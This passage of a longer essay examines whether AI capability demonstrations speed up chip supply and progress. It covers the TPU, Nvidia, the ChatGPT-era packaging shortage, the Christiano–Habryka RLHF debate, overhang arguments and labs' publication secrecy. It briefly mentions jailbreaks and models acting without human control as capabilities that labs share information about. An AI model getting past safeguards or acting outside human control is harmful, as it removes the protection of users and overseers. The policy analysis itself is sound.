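The closest thing to a real test of their example is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for its own data centres. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognise speech. Its engineers then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*).

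A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The TPU does this with a grid of 256 by 256 simple units, which pass numbers directly to their neighbours so that the chip doesn't have to keep fetching them from memory. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 700 million cycles a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

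On Google's own programs, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU Google was using at the time.

Feldman (2016) reported that Google ran its TPU chips for about a year without telling its users. Google announced them on 18 May 2016. On 10 May 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, its first chip with tensor cores, which are small units that multiply matrices. TOP500's *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU* suggested that the tensor cores had brought something of the TPU's design into the GPU.

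Nvidia could not have designed the whole V100 in response to Google's TPU announcement. It announced the V100 only 51 weeks later, and Google had needed 15 months for a much simpler chip on a rushed schedule. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time to design, manufacture and install such a chip at two to three years. In a launch statement reproduced in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Launches Revolutionary Volta GPU Platform*, Nvidia said its engineers had spent over three years on Volta, the design behind the V100, so they must have started by the spring of 2014, before Google had a TPU in service. Nvidia had been using the name Volta since 2013, according to *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* (Smith, 2017), and the US government chose Volta for its supercomputers in 2014 (AIwire, 2017).

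None of these dates shows when Nvidia decided to include tensor cores, and it might have added them late. An Nvidia vice president told AIwire that Volta was "a completely different processor" from its predecessor, not the old design with tensor cores attached. That makes a hurried addition less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nvidia could also have heard about the TPU privately before May 2016, though there is no public evidence that it did. Google and Nvidia both had good reason to speed up the same multiplication, and engineers had known about grids like the TPU's since around 1980, so independent rediscovery is enough to explain the resemblance.

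Other companies seem to have reacted to Google's 2016 announcement of the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues report in a later paper that Intel bought two makers of neural network chips, Nervana and Movidius, within four months. They also report that over 18 months investors put $1.5 billion into 45 start-ups, and Amazon and Alibaba began designing their own chips. Google did not publish the TPU's design in any detail until April 2017, so Intel made its purchases knowing little more than that Google had built such a chip and was pleased with it.

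The list comes from Google engineers writing about Google's chip, and it probably gives the TPU too much credit. Both companies that Intel bought existed before the announcement. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten one of the world's best Go players, which also made neural networks look like a good investment. Even if the TPU caused only part of the spending, this is the kind of demonstration effect that Hobbhahn and Räuker feared, although the effect on investors and Nvidia's competitors is clearer than the effect on Nvidia.

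### Chips built for transformers

Google built the TPU because speech recognition with neural networks had started to work. The same thing could happen on a larger scale with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Jouppi and colleagues report that transformers made up 21% of Google's production work on neural networks 15 months after the transformer paper's formal publication that December. By 2026, transformers accounted for 74% of the work on Google's training chips.

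In March 2022 Nvidia announced the H100, a chip with a feature called the Transformer Engine. Developers had mostly been training models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers need half the memory, and the H100 can multiply them twice as fast, but they cover a much narrower range, so very large or very small values get lost. The Transformer Engine tracks how large the numbers in each layer of a model are, rescales them to fit the range, and switches to 16 bits where 8 would reduce accuracy too much.

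Nvidia announced the H100 almost five years after the transformer and 22 months after GPT-3. If a chip takes two to three years to develop, the company had probably settled the main plan before it saw GPT-3, though it could still have changed some details. It didn't need GPT-3 to learn that transformers were important, because its researchers had trained Megatron-LM, a large transformer, in 2019. GPT-3 didn't lead to the A100 either, since Nvidia announced that chip two weeks before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The A100 accounts for most of the fall in the cost of replicating GPT-3.

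Designing chips around a particular kind of model may also matter less than the name "Transformer Engine" implies. Between 2017 and 2025, the peak speed of Google's training chips rose about a hundredfold, from 46 trillion to 4,614 trillion operations a second. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled the speed, and the other factor of 50 came from making everything bigger and faster, including the grids of multipliers. The chips kept the basic layout Google designed before the transformer paper came out.

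Better chips also help people discover better models. In his March 2022 keynote, quoted in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, Nvidia's chief executive claimed that faster computing had made the transformer possible. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is reasonable. Because chips and models influence each other, the effect of any single model on chip design is hard to isolate.

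### ChatGPT and the packaging shortage

The effect of demand is easier to see. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the following September, customers couldn't get enough AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of these chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google design. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said that month that the shortage was in advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, rather than in the chips themselves. Demand for this step had unexpectedly tripled in a year, Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC: Shortage of Nvidia's AI GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*, and TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. Liu expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months, and the company planned to double its packaging capacity by the end of 2024.

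TSMC was supplying 80% of a demand that had tripled in a year. If it had been meeting all its orders a year earlier, it was already packaging 2.4 times as much. It probably started by using spare capacity and adding machines to existing plants. New buildings came later, including a $2.9 billion packaging plant.

A tripling that surprised the manufacturer is strong evidence that something changed quickly after November 2022, and nobody has suggested a more likely trigger than ChatGPT and the rush to compete with it. ChatGPT was not the only cause, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and other large companies were announcing their own systems. Demand can also look greater than it is during a shortage, because a customer who expects to receive 80% of an order has a reason to ask for more.

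The spending has since grown far beyond what TSMC was planning for. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026, compared with $6.7 billion in the same quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than they spent in 2025. Most of that is for data centres and their equipment. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

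### From an order to cheaper computing

Suppose a laboratory's new model persuades a competitor to buy more computing power. How long that takes depends on how much it wants. Epoch AI estimated the delays in 2025:

| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
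| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

At first, extra orders make computing scarcer for everyone else. While TSMC was short of packaging capacity, universities and small companies that couldn't outbid the large buyers had to wait longer or pay more. Total supply rises once TSMC and its suppliers expand, which took about two years after ChatGPT's release. The additional revenue also pays for new designs, and a chip whose design began in early 2023 would have reached data centres in 2025 or 2026. Computing then becomes cheaper per operation, older chips become easier to rent, and the access effect brings in more developers.

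Rivals matched GPT-3 and o1 within months, so they mostly used chips that were already on sale or on order. When a demonstration leads chip makers to produce more or better chips, those chips arrive later, when the methods behind the demonstration may no longer be secret. They help developers with whatever they are building by then.

A cheaper method could also reduce orders. If a laboratory announces that it has cut the cost of a training run by a third, each run needs a third fewer chips, but developers may want more runs or larger ones. Suppose E is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount of training responds to its cost. Chip orders then change by a factor of

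(3/2)^(E − 1)

If E is 2, orders rise by 50%, and if E is 0.5, they fall by 18%. Investors seem to have feared a low E in January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, a week after DeepSeek released R1, a model reputed to be cheap to train. Spending on chips kept rising, which suggests the investors were wrong, although other things were also pushing it up.

### Why hiding the method isn't enough

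Keeping a training method secret may stop a rival from copying it without slowing growth in the supply of computing that the rival will eventually use. TSMC could tell from its orders that it should buy more packaging machines, without needing to know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. OpenAI withheld o1's training method, but customers could still use o1, decide that reasoning models were worth paying for, and create demand for the chips that run them.

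A laboratory that releases no product still has to buy chips. Nvidia can infer from an order for 100,000 chips that a well-informed buyer expects large training runs to be worthwhile. Nvidia also reports its revenue every quarter, so other developers and their investors soon learn that someone is buying. The data centres are also hard to hide from power companies and neighbours. xAI's Colossus used over 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3 and needed around 300 megawatts by 2025, according to Epoch AI.

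The supplier may learn technical details too. When Nvidia's engineers help a customer diagnose a slow training run, they can see which operations take the most time. Even if they have promised not to share this with competitors, they can make those operations faster in the next chip, which Nvidia will also sell to those competitors.

Google avoids some of this by designing its own chips. Its engineers can tailor a chip to an unpublished method without telling Nvidia, and Google kept the first TPU quiet until it chose to announce it. But TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so Google's orders still help to justify new factories and packaging plants that serve TSMC's other customers. Few laboratories have the money or staff to design their own chips.

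### Ten billion dollars or two weeks

The best-documented debate about how much a single demonstration speeds up AI progress took place in early 2023, in the comments on Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In the post, he defended that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He guessed that his research there from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

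Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought this was far too low. He argued that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he considered it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would have developed it soon, since the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

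Christiano replied that the product had mattered more than the method. ChatGPT was the first of these models OpenAI had built for ordinary users to talk to, and it was easy to try. People had not noticed how much language models had improved, but they would have found out by the time GPT-4 came out. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

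Christiano also suspected that Habryka was crediting ChatGPT with more influence than there was to go round, given everything else that affects investment. Habryka then spelled out his assumptions:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including what Google, Microsoft and similar companies spent internally.
- Investment varies by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on how well particular products do. This leaves $50–125 billion for products to explain.
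- ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product, so it could plausibly account for 8–20% of that amount, which is about $10 billion.

Christiano was willing to accept the figure on such a broad definition. He put it at 2–5% of total investment and guessed that an increase of this size could make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrive one to two weeks sooner. He expected an effect of less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the world would have gained one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

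Habryka put the effect closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought a dollar drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of the money would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically, and from the further investment he expected to follow.

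A simple formula, which neither of them used, shows what matters most. If spending is higher by a fraction g for T years, and each 1% of extra spending speeds up progress by β%, then the time saved is roughly

52 × β × g × T weeks

If β is 0.4, spending 5% more for one year saves about a week. But another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated and that the major companies could usefully spend only about $50 billion in 2023. In that case, $10 billion would be 20% of the total, and the same formula gives four weeks. Nobody in the exchange had measured β or had a reliable figure for total investment.

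Christiano suggested a better question, which was how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on its own, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by at most 15 weeks, and AGI by less, because progress doesn't depend only on investment. In later years such a shift involves very large sums. The four large companies planned to spend $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, so $10 billion was about twelve days' growth. An estimate in dollars can therefore sound huge even when the same shift, measured in weeks, sounds trivial.

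In 2022, months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a paper describing how it used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The paper caused no rush comparable to the one that followed ChatGPT, which supports Christiano's view that the product was mostly responsible for the boom. If he was right, OpenAI could have kept RLHF entirely secret and still set off the boom by releasing the same chatbot. Secrecy matters more on Habryka's view, but only if rivals would have struggled to make a successful chatbot without the method. Both agreed that the number of developers drawn into the race might matter more than a speedup of a few weeks.

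### Is it better to use the chips as they arrive?

Christiano had another reason not to regret the acceleration. If developers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt when they realised their mistake. He thought it much better for the first AI systems able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers would already have used up most of the easy gains from spending more. At $1 billion, somebody could quickly scale up tenfold. He expected most useful safety research to happen on systems close to the dangerous ones, so he wanted the last stages to be slow.

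This is a version of the overhang argument. An overhang is the gap between what developers have built and what they could quickly build with the chips, money and methods available. In one forum debate, a supporter calculated how large the gap might become if developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs for three years. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good, would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. Better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and a growing willingness to spend would add a factor of 8. The three factors multiply to about 33,000.

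The calculation assumes that nothing else would change, but chip makers plan their factories and designs around expected orders. If laboratories stopped buying for larger training runs, Nvidia and TSMC would have less reason to expand. Suppose the supply of AI chips would normally grow 2.2-fold a year, but only 1.3-fold without the excitement about new models. After two years, developers would have 1.7 times as many chips instead of 4.8 times as many. Some demand would remain, because people would still want to run existing models and play video games. But if demonstrations greatly increase the supply of chips, fewer demonstrations should also lead to a much smaller overhang.

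According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a later jump would require a limit on training runs to end suddenly, or developers to find a way around it, and developers would then have to catch up quickly with where they would have been without the limit. The post expects something between full catch-up and progress that merely resumes at its old rate. Developers learn from each run how to do a larger one, and they use the revenue, staff and data gained from one model to build the next, so they can't skip several steps just because they have the chips.

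The post also points out that the argument clearly doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, including slowing the spread of ideas. A laboratory that keeps a training method to itself, for example, does not stop anyone else from using their chips. Withholding the method might still leave a small overhang of another kind, because a rival that later obtains it can suddenly get more out of chips it already owns. Christiano's worry about public ignorance applies more to a laboratory that hides a striking result, since everyone else may then underestimate how advanced AI has become.

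Other critics reject the idea that steady acceleration is safer. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that intelligence may have thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing might find much better algorithms or chip designs, and thousands of faster systems could follow soon after. Even without such a discovery, training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy, so developers who had trained a dangerous model could then run a great many copies.

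The website also calls the argument an excuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used it in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then set out to build far more computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, he was trying to raise $7 trillion for this in early 2024. A bad motive would not make the argument wrong, but building more chips is a real problem for it. A developer who uses the available hardware to avoid a future surplus, but in doing so persuades others to build much more hardware, may leave a larger stock for somebody to exploit later.

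### Memory, power and time

Hardware feedback has physical limits, and some have tightened. The peak speed of Google's training chips rose a hundredfold between 2017 and 2025, but the rate at which they can fetch data from main memory rose only tenfold, from 700 to 7,300 gigabytes a second. In the time it took to fetch one byte, a chip could do about 66 operations in 2017 and about 630 in 2025, counting 8-bit operations. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the chip idle part of the time. Building more processors therefore helps less than their peak speeds suggest unless the makers of fast memory can keep up.

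Electricity is another constraint. Google's largest training system in 2025 had 3,600 times the peak performance of its 2017 system, and its chips were designed to draw 123 times as much power in total. Jouppi and colleagues report that power for new data centres is now so hard to secure that designers care more about performance per watt than performance per dollar. Epoch AI notes that large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Even if a chip maker fully meets new demand, its customers may not have enough power to run the chips.

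Epoch AI expected such delays to soon slow the growth of computing. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the time between planning and use, because larger expansions require new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Investors therefore wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before they fund the next. If the 2025 trend continued, a single developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that the delays would push this to about 2035. Spending plans for 2026 show little sign of a slowdown so far, though companies spend much of the money before the computing it buys is running. Some companies have also built faster than Epoch AI's typical figures, including xAI, which finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

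These limits reduce how much another demonstration can speed up chip makers. In 2022 ChatGPT revealed demand that chip makers had not expected, and they had room to increase production. When buyers already want every chip TSMC can package and every megawatt they can connect, another impressive model mostly changes who gets the chips and power, and at what price. It can still lead someone to pay for a new factory, but developers would wait another four or five years for its chips.

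## What laboratories publish, delay and withhold

A laboratory can't stop its success from increasing chip sales, but it can decide how much to publish about its methods. Since 2018, laboratories have tried very different restrictions, some out of fear of catastrophe and some for commercial reasons.

MIRI had the most restrictive non-disclosure policy, which set no date for releasing results and allowed exceptions mainly when the institute expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI did not think every finding was dangerous. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large the rounding errors might be, which makes a program more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI could have been sure of recognising a safety result of that kind, it would have wanted to spread it as widely as possible.

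The institute was also open to sharing unfinished work with a project that had "a commitment to the common good, an adequate security mindset" and an interest in the same questions, but no project is publicly known to have qualified.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it private, had largely failed and would no longer be its main focus. By 2024 its priorities were policy and public communication. The experiment that Jack Clark had welcomed produced little evidence about acceleration, because competitors would probably have gained little from reading the research if it didn't work.

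### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

When OpenAI released its Charter in 2018, it published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would matter more. It also believed it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which is close to Hobbhahn and Räuker's "gaining control" view. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Helping would presumably have meant handing over capability-relevant methods. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has ever acted on the promise.

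In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper about the model but released only a version less than a tenth of the size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

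OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 kept the full model from the public for nine months but did little to hide the method. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The delay may have given researchers time to study misuse, which was OpenAI's stated aim, but it is unlikely to have slowed other developers much.

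OpenAI did almost the opposite with GPT-4. In March 2023 it advertised the model's test scores and began selling access, but its technical report left out the model's size, design, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI withheld these details from the public indefinitely, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on whether to disclose more.

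### Anthropic's first Claude and DeepMind's embargo

Anthropic gave a reason closer to the argument for restricted sharing. It said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before GPT-4 came out, that it generally did not publish its capabilities work. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes the purpose as avoiding speeding up AI progress.

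Anthropic also delayed releasing Claude. It had trained the first version by the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research and did not offer it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic said that by then Claude was less far ahead of what the public could already use. In April 2022, however, it had published a paper describing how it trained a helpful assistant with RLHF, so specialists could learn that the technique worked before the public could try Claude.

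In April 2026, Anthropic publicised what Claude Mythos Preview could do but limited access to selected users. Those users received the model's outputs but not the method for building it.

Google DeepMind restricts the publication of research papers. Wasil and colleagues report that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in an interview with TIME that the industry's culture of open publication might need to end. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making authors persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The newspaper said the main reason was to keep a competitive edge.

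Six months is a long delay in this field. If DeepMind waited that long to publish a method that cut the cost of training by a third, its rivals would probably have made an equal saving in other ways by then, though they could still add DeepMind's method to their own.

### Safety or business?

Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, wrote that Anthropic was holding back its capability findings "for competitive purposes". The phrase is his summary, not a quotation from Anthropic. Less than a year earlier, the company had given a safety reason for the same practice, and a company can have both motives. Albergotti traced the industry's wider decline in publishing to the release of ChatGPT, after which leading companies asked employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing altogether. That timing suggests a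 mainly commercial motive.

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. If it mostly feared acceleration, it would keep quiet about striking results while it was ahead, and it might share its methods with other careful laboratories. If it mostly wanted customers, it would advertise its results and hide its methods from all competitors, including careful ones. Since ChatGPT, the leading companies have mostly followed the second pattern. Anthropic's treatment of the first Claude is the clearest exception.

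Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, warned that a company might adopt an overly strict release policy to protect its intellectual property and call it social responsibility. Commercial secrecy can still slow competitors. But a company with only commercial reasons for secrecy will publish whenever that is more profitable, as Nvidia did with its software for training large models. It also has no reason to make an exception to its secrecy for aligned organisations.

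The best available count of what companies publish is in Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies contributed to 383 papers on safety and reliability. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers also divided the credit according to each institution's share of the authors:

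| | Safety and reliability papers | All generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 255 | 1,527 | 17% |
| Six universities | 438 | 3,578 | 12% |

Companies therefore devoted a somewhat larger share of their publications to safety. They may have been publishing safety work while withholding capability work, or they may simply have done more safety research. Google DeepMind published 969 of the companies' papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62, so the totals mostly reflect DeepMind's output.

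DeepMind's output also fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than that of any other organization except Meta, which the researchers set aside because their data on it were incomplete. They cite the Financial Times report as a possible explanation. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have much less reason to hide research from competitors, so part of the fall probably has another cause, such as gaps in the publication database. The data appear to lack the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on using RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations.

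Even a perfect count of publications would miss changes in how much each one reveals. The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report each count as one, although the GPT-3 paper explained much more about how to build the model. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

### What each restriction leaves exposed

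The restrictions affect the four things that can leak in different ways:

| Restriction | Fact that it works | Method | Trained model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's non-disclosure, from 2018 | Mostly withheld | Mostly withheld | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Announced | Mostly published | Delayed nine months | Samples published, full access delayed |
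| First Claude, 2022–23 | Partly held back for about a year | Partly published | Withheld | Held back for about a year, then sold |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Announced | Withheld | Withheld | Sold |
| DeepMind's embargo, 2025 | Papers delayed, products on sale | Delayed six months | Not affected | Not affected |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Announced | Withheld | Withheld | Selected users only |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview did not reduce the demonstration effect, because both companies publicly described what the models could do. DeepMind's embargo can hide a result that appears only in a paper, but not an ability that customers can see in Gemini. MIRI could keep its results private because it had no products to sell.

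Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching it might affect acceleration, according to the safety document that accompanied the model. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less than GPT-3 would both reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that a quiet launch may do little to reduce acceleration when a product gives people a new ability they can easily try. The excitement over users' experiments with GPT-3 supports this.

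### What it would take to keep a result quiet

A rule against announcing results would be fairly easy to follow for a result that only saves money. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to do a $150 million training run for $100 million. If it trains the same model and charges the same prices, outsiders see nothing unusual, and the laboratory keeps the extra $50 million. If it instead spends the full $150 million on a better model, rivals will notice the improvement, but they can't easily tell whether it came from a new method, better data or more chips.

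A new ability is much harder to hide, because customers won't pay for it until they can use it. To hide one, a company would have to cancel the blog post and the table of test scores, and either keep the model off the market or weaken it until it was no better than the models already on sale. It couldn't use the result to impress investors or job applicants, and it would have to make sure no early tester described it. It would have to keep this up until a rival demonstrated the same ability, which might take months and would give that rival the first sales.

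The company could still use the model for its own research, which would preserve some of the model's value. But if it used the model to build a better one, it would have an even more striking result to hide, and outsiders would know less and less about what it had built.

Governments and companies have been moving towards disclosing more about capabilities. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models, though it was unclear how anyone would enforce this. Google and Meta had not signed. A company can keep this promise without revealing how it trained a model, but a public account of what the model can do creates a demonstration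 effect. Fewer people would learn of the capabilities if the company told only a regulator.

### What rival laboratories tell one another

Competing laboratories do share confidential information with each other, but nearly all the exchanges that they have made public concern safety and threats. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement, which it described as "narrowly scoped". Members may share information about:

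- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and ways of corrupting its training data.
- Threats, including who might try to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping people to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. They had also used their sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. It said its arrangements protected members' intellectual property, so it evidently did not expect them to share their training recipes.

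Sharing information in one of the three categories could still cause a demonstration effect. If a member warned the others that its unreleased model could carry out a new kind of cyberattack, its strongest competitors would learn that such a model was possible before the public did. The warning might well be justified, since those competitors could prepare safeguards for their own models, but they are also the companies best able to build a similar model quickly.

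Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in April 2026 the three companies were also using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. The companies share information with each other to keep their models' outputs away from other developers. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two declined to comment.

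In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They gave each other API access with some safeguards relaxed, and published the findings that August. Each company learned how the other's models behaved and something about how the other tested for danger, but neither shared model weights or training methods.

The clearest known case of a frontier laboratory sharing confidential capability methods with another developer is OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which also develops its own models. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models. Those rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft got this access as OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing, not because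 OpenAI had judged it to be especially careful.

Cooperation between laboratories increased in late 2026 but did not extend to sharing methods. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a plan for an organisation modelled on the body that oversees American brokers. The organisation would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors (Li Jia, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*, 2026, in Chinese).

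The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed in December on dates for appointing outside auditors and introducing internal controls. The reported plans do not include exchanging training methods or restricting their publication.

Competition law may be one reason, since leading companies that shared methods among themselves and excluded smaller competitors could be accused of running a cartel. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information responsibly. Kitson also describes a proposal from two American senators that would exempt some sharing from antitrust law, but only for data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would not cover aligned laboratories that wanted to pool their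 training methods.

### Advice on when to publish

In 2021, the Partnership on AI made six recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and its possible effects, and to make discussing those effects a normal part of research. It asked the heads of research groups to review possible harms earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify them. It suggested that conferences and journals consider possible harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

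None of the six calls for a laboratory to keep methods from careless competitors. Partnership on AI separately describes several ways to delay publication. A researcher can wait until safeguards are ready, release weaker versions first, announce a release date in advance, or wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing. Waiting for a rival would preserve the head start for longest, but the researcher would need to know what the rival is about to do. The organisation also warns that outsiders may work out the withheld part of a project from what the researchers thought was safe to publish.

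Wasil and colleagues were more concerned with catastrophe. They argued that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI were very careful, the least careful 10% might be the most likely to deploy a dangerous system, so open publication disproportionately helps the groups that should worry us most. They also pointed out that a laboratory can later publish something it withheld, but can't take back what it has published. They recommended that each laboratory create a review board from its safety and security teams and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model.

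They also proposed that laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories, so that a researcher could prove who made a discovery first without publishing it. Gregory Breit's committee offered physicists something similar in 1940, when it promised that withheld papers would keep their original dates. This might satisfy researchers who worry about credit, but it wouldn't give a company much reason to delay a profitable product.

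## What secrecy costs safety research

A laboratory that withholds a paper to avoid helping careless competitors also withholds it from researchers who could use it to make AI safer. People who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree about whether withholding the paper is worth that loss, especially when the paper is about safety.

Tamsin Leake, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), took one of the strictest positions. Leake urged colleagues to stop publishing ideas and results about AI and to discuss them only in private with researchers they trust. In Leake's view, the priority is to learn how to align a superintelligence before anyone builds one. A finding that helps both efforts can do harm, because far more people and money go into building powerful systems than into alignment, and because more of the work on alignment must be done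 in sequence. Leake thought that even small contributions to capabilities did harm. Drawing attention to useful ideas that were already public did too, an everyday research example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

A critic replied with a hypothetical in which ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on safety, and both groups are equally good. If every safety researcher switched sides, capability research would speed up by only about 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, safety research might slow by half. The comparison assumes that safety researchers' ideas are no more useful for capabilities than anyone else's, so it would fail if a few of those ideas were far more useful, as Habryka thought RLHF was.

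### What Hyena took from interpretability

Much of the argument concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Researchers who learn why a design works may also see how to improve it. The usual example is Hyena, a 2023 alternative to the transformer.

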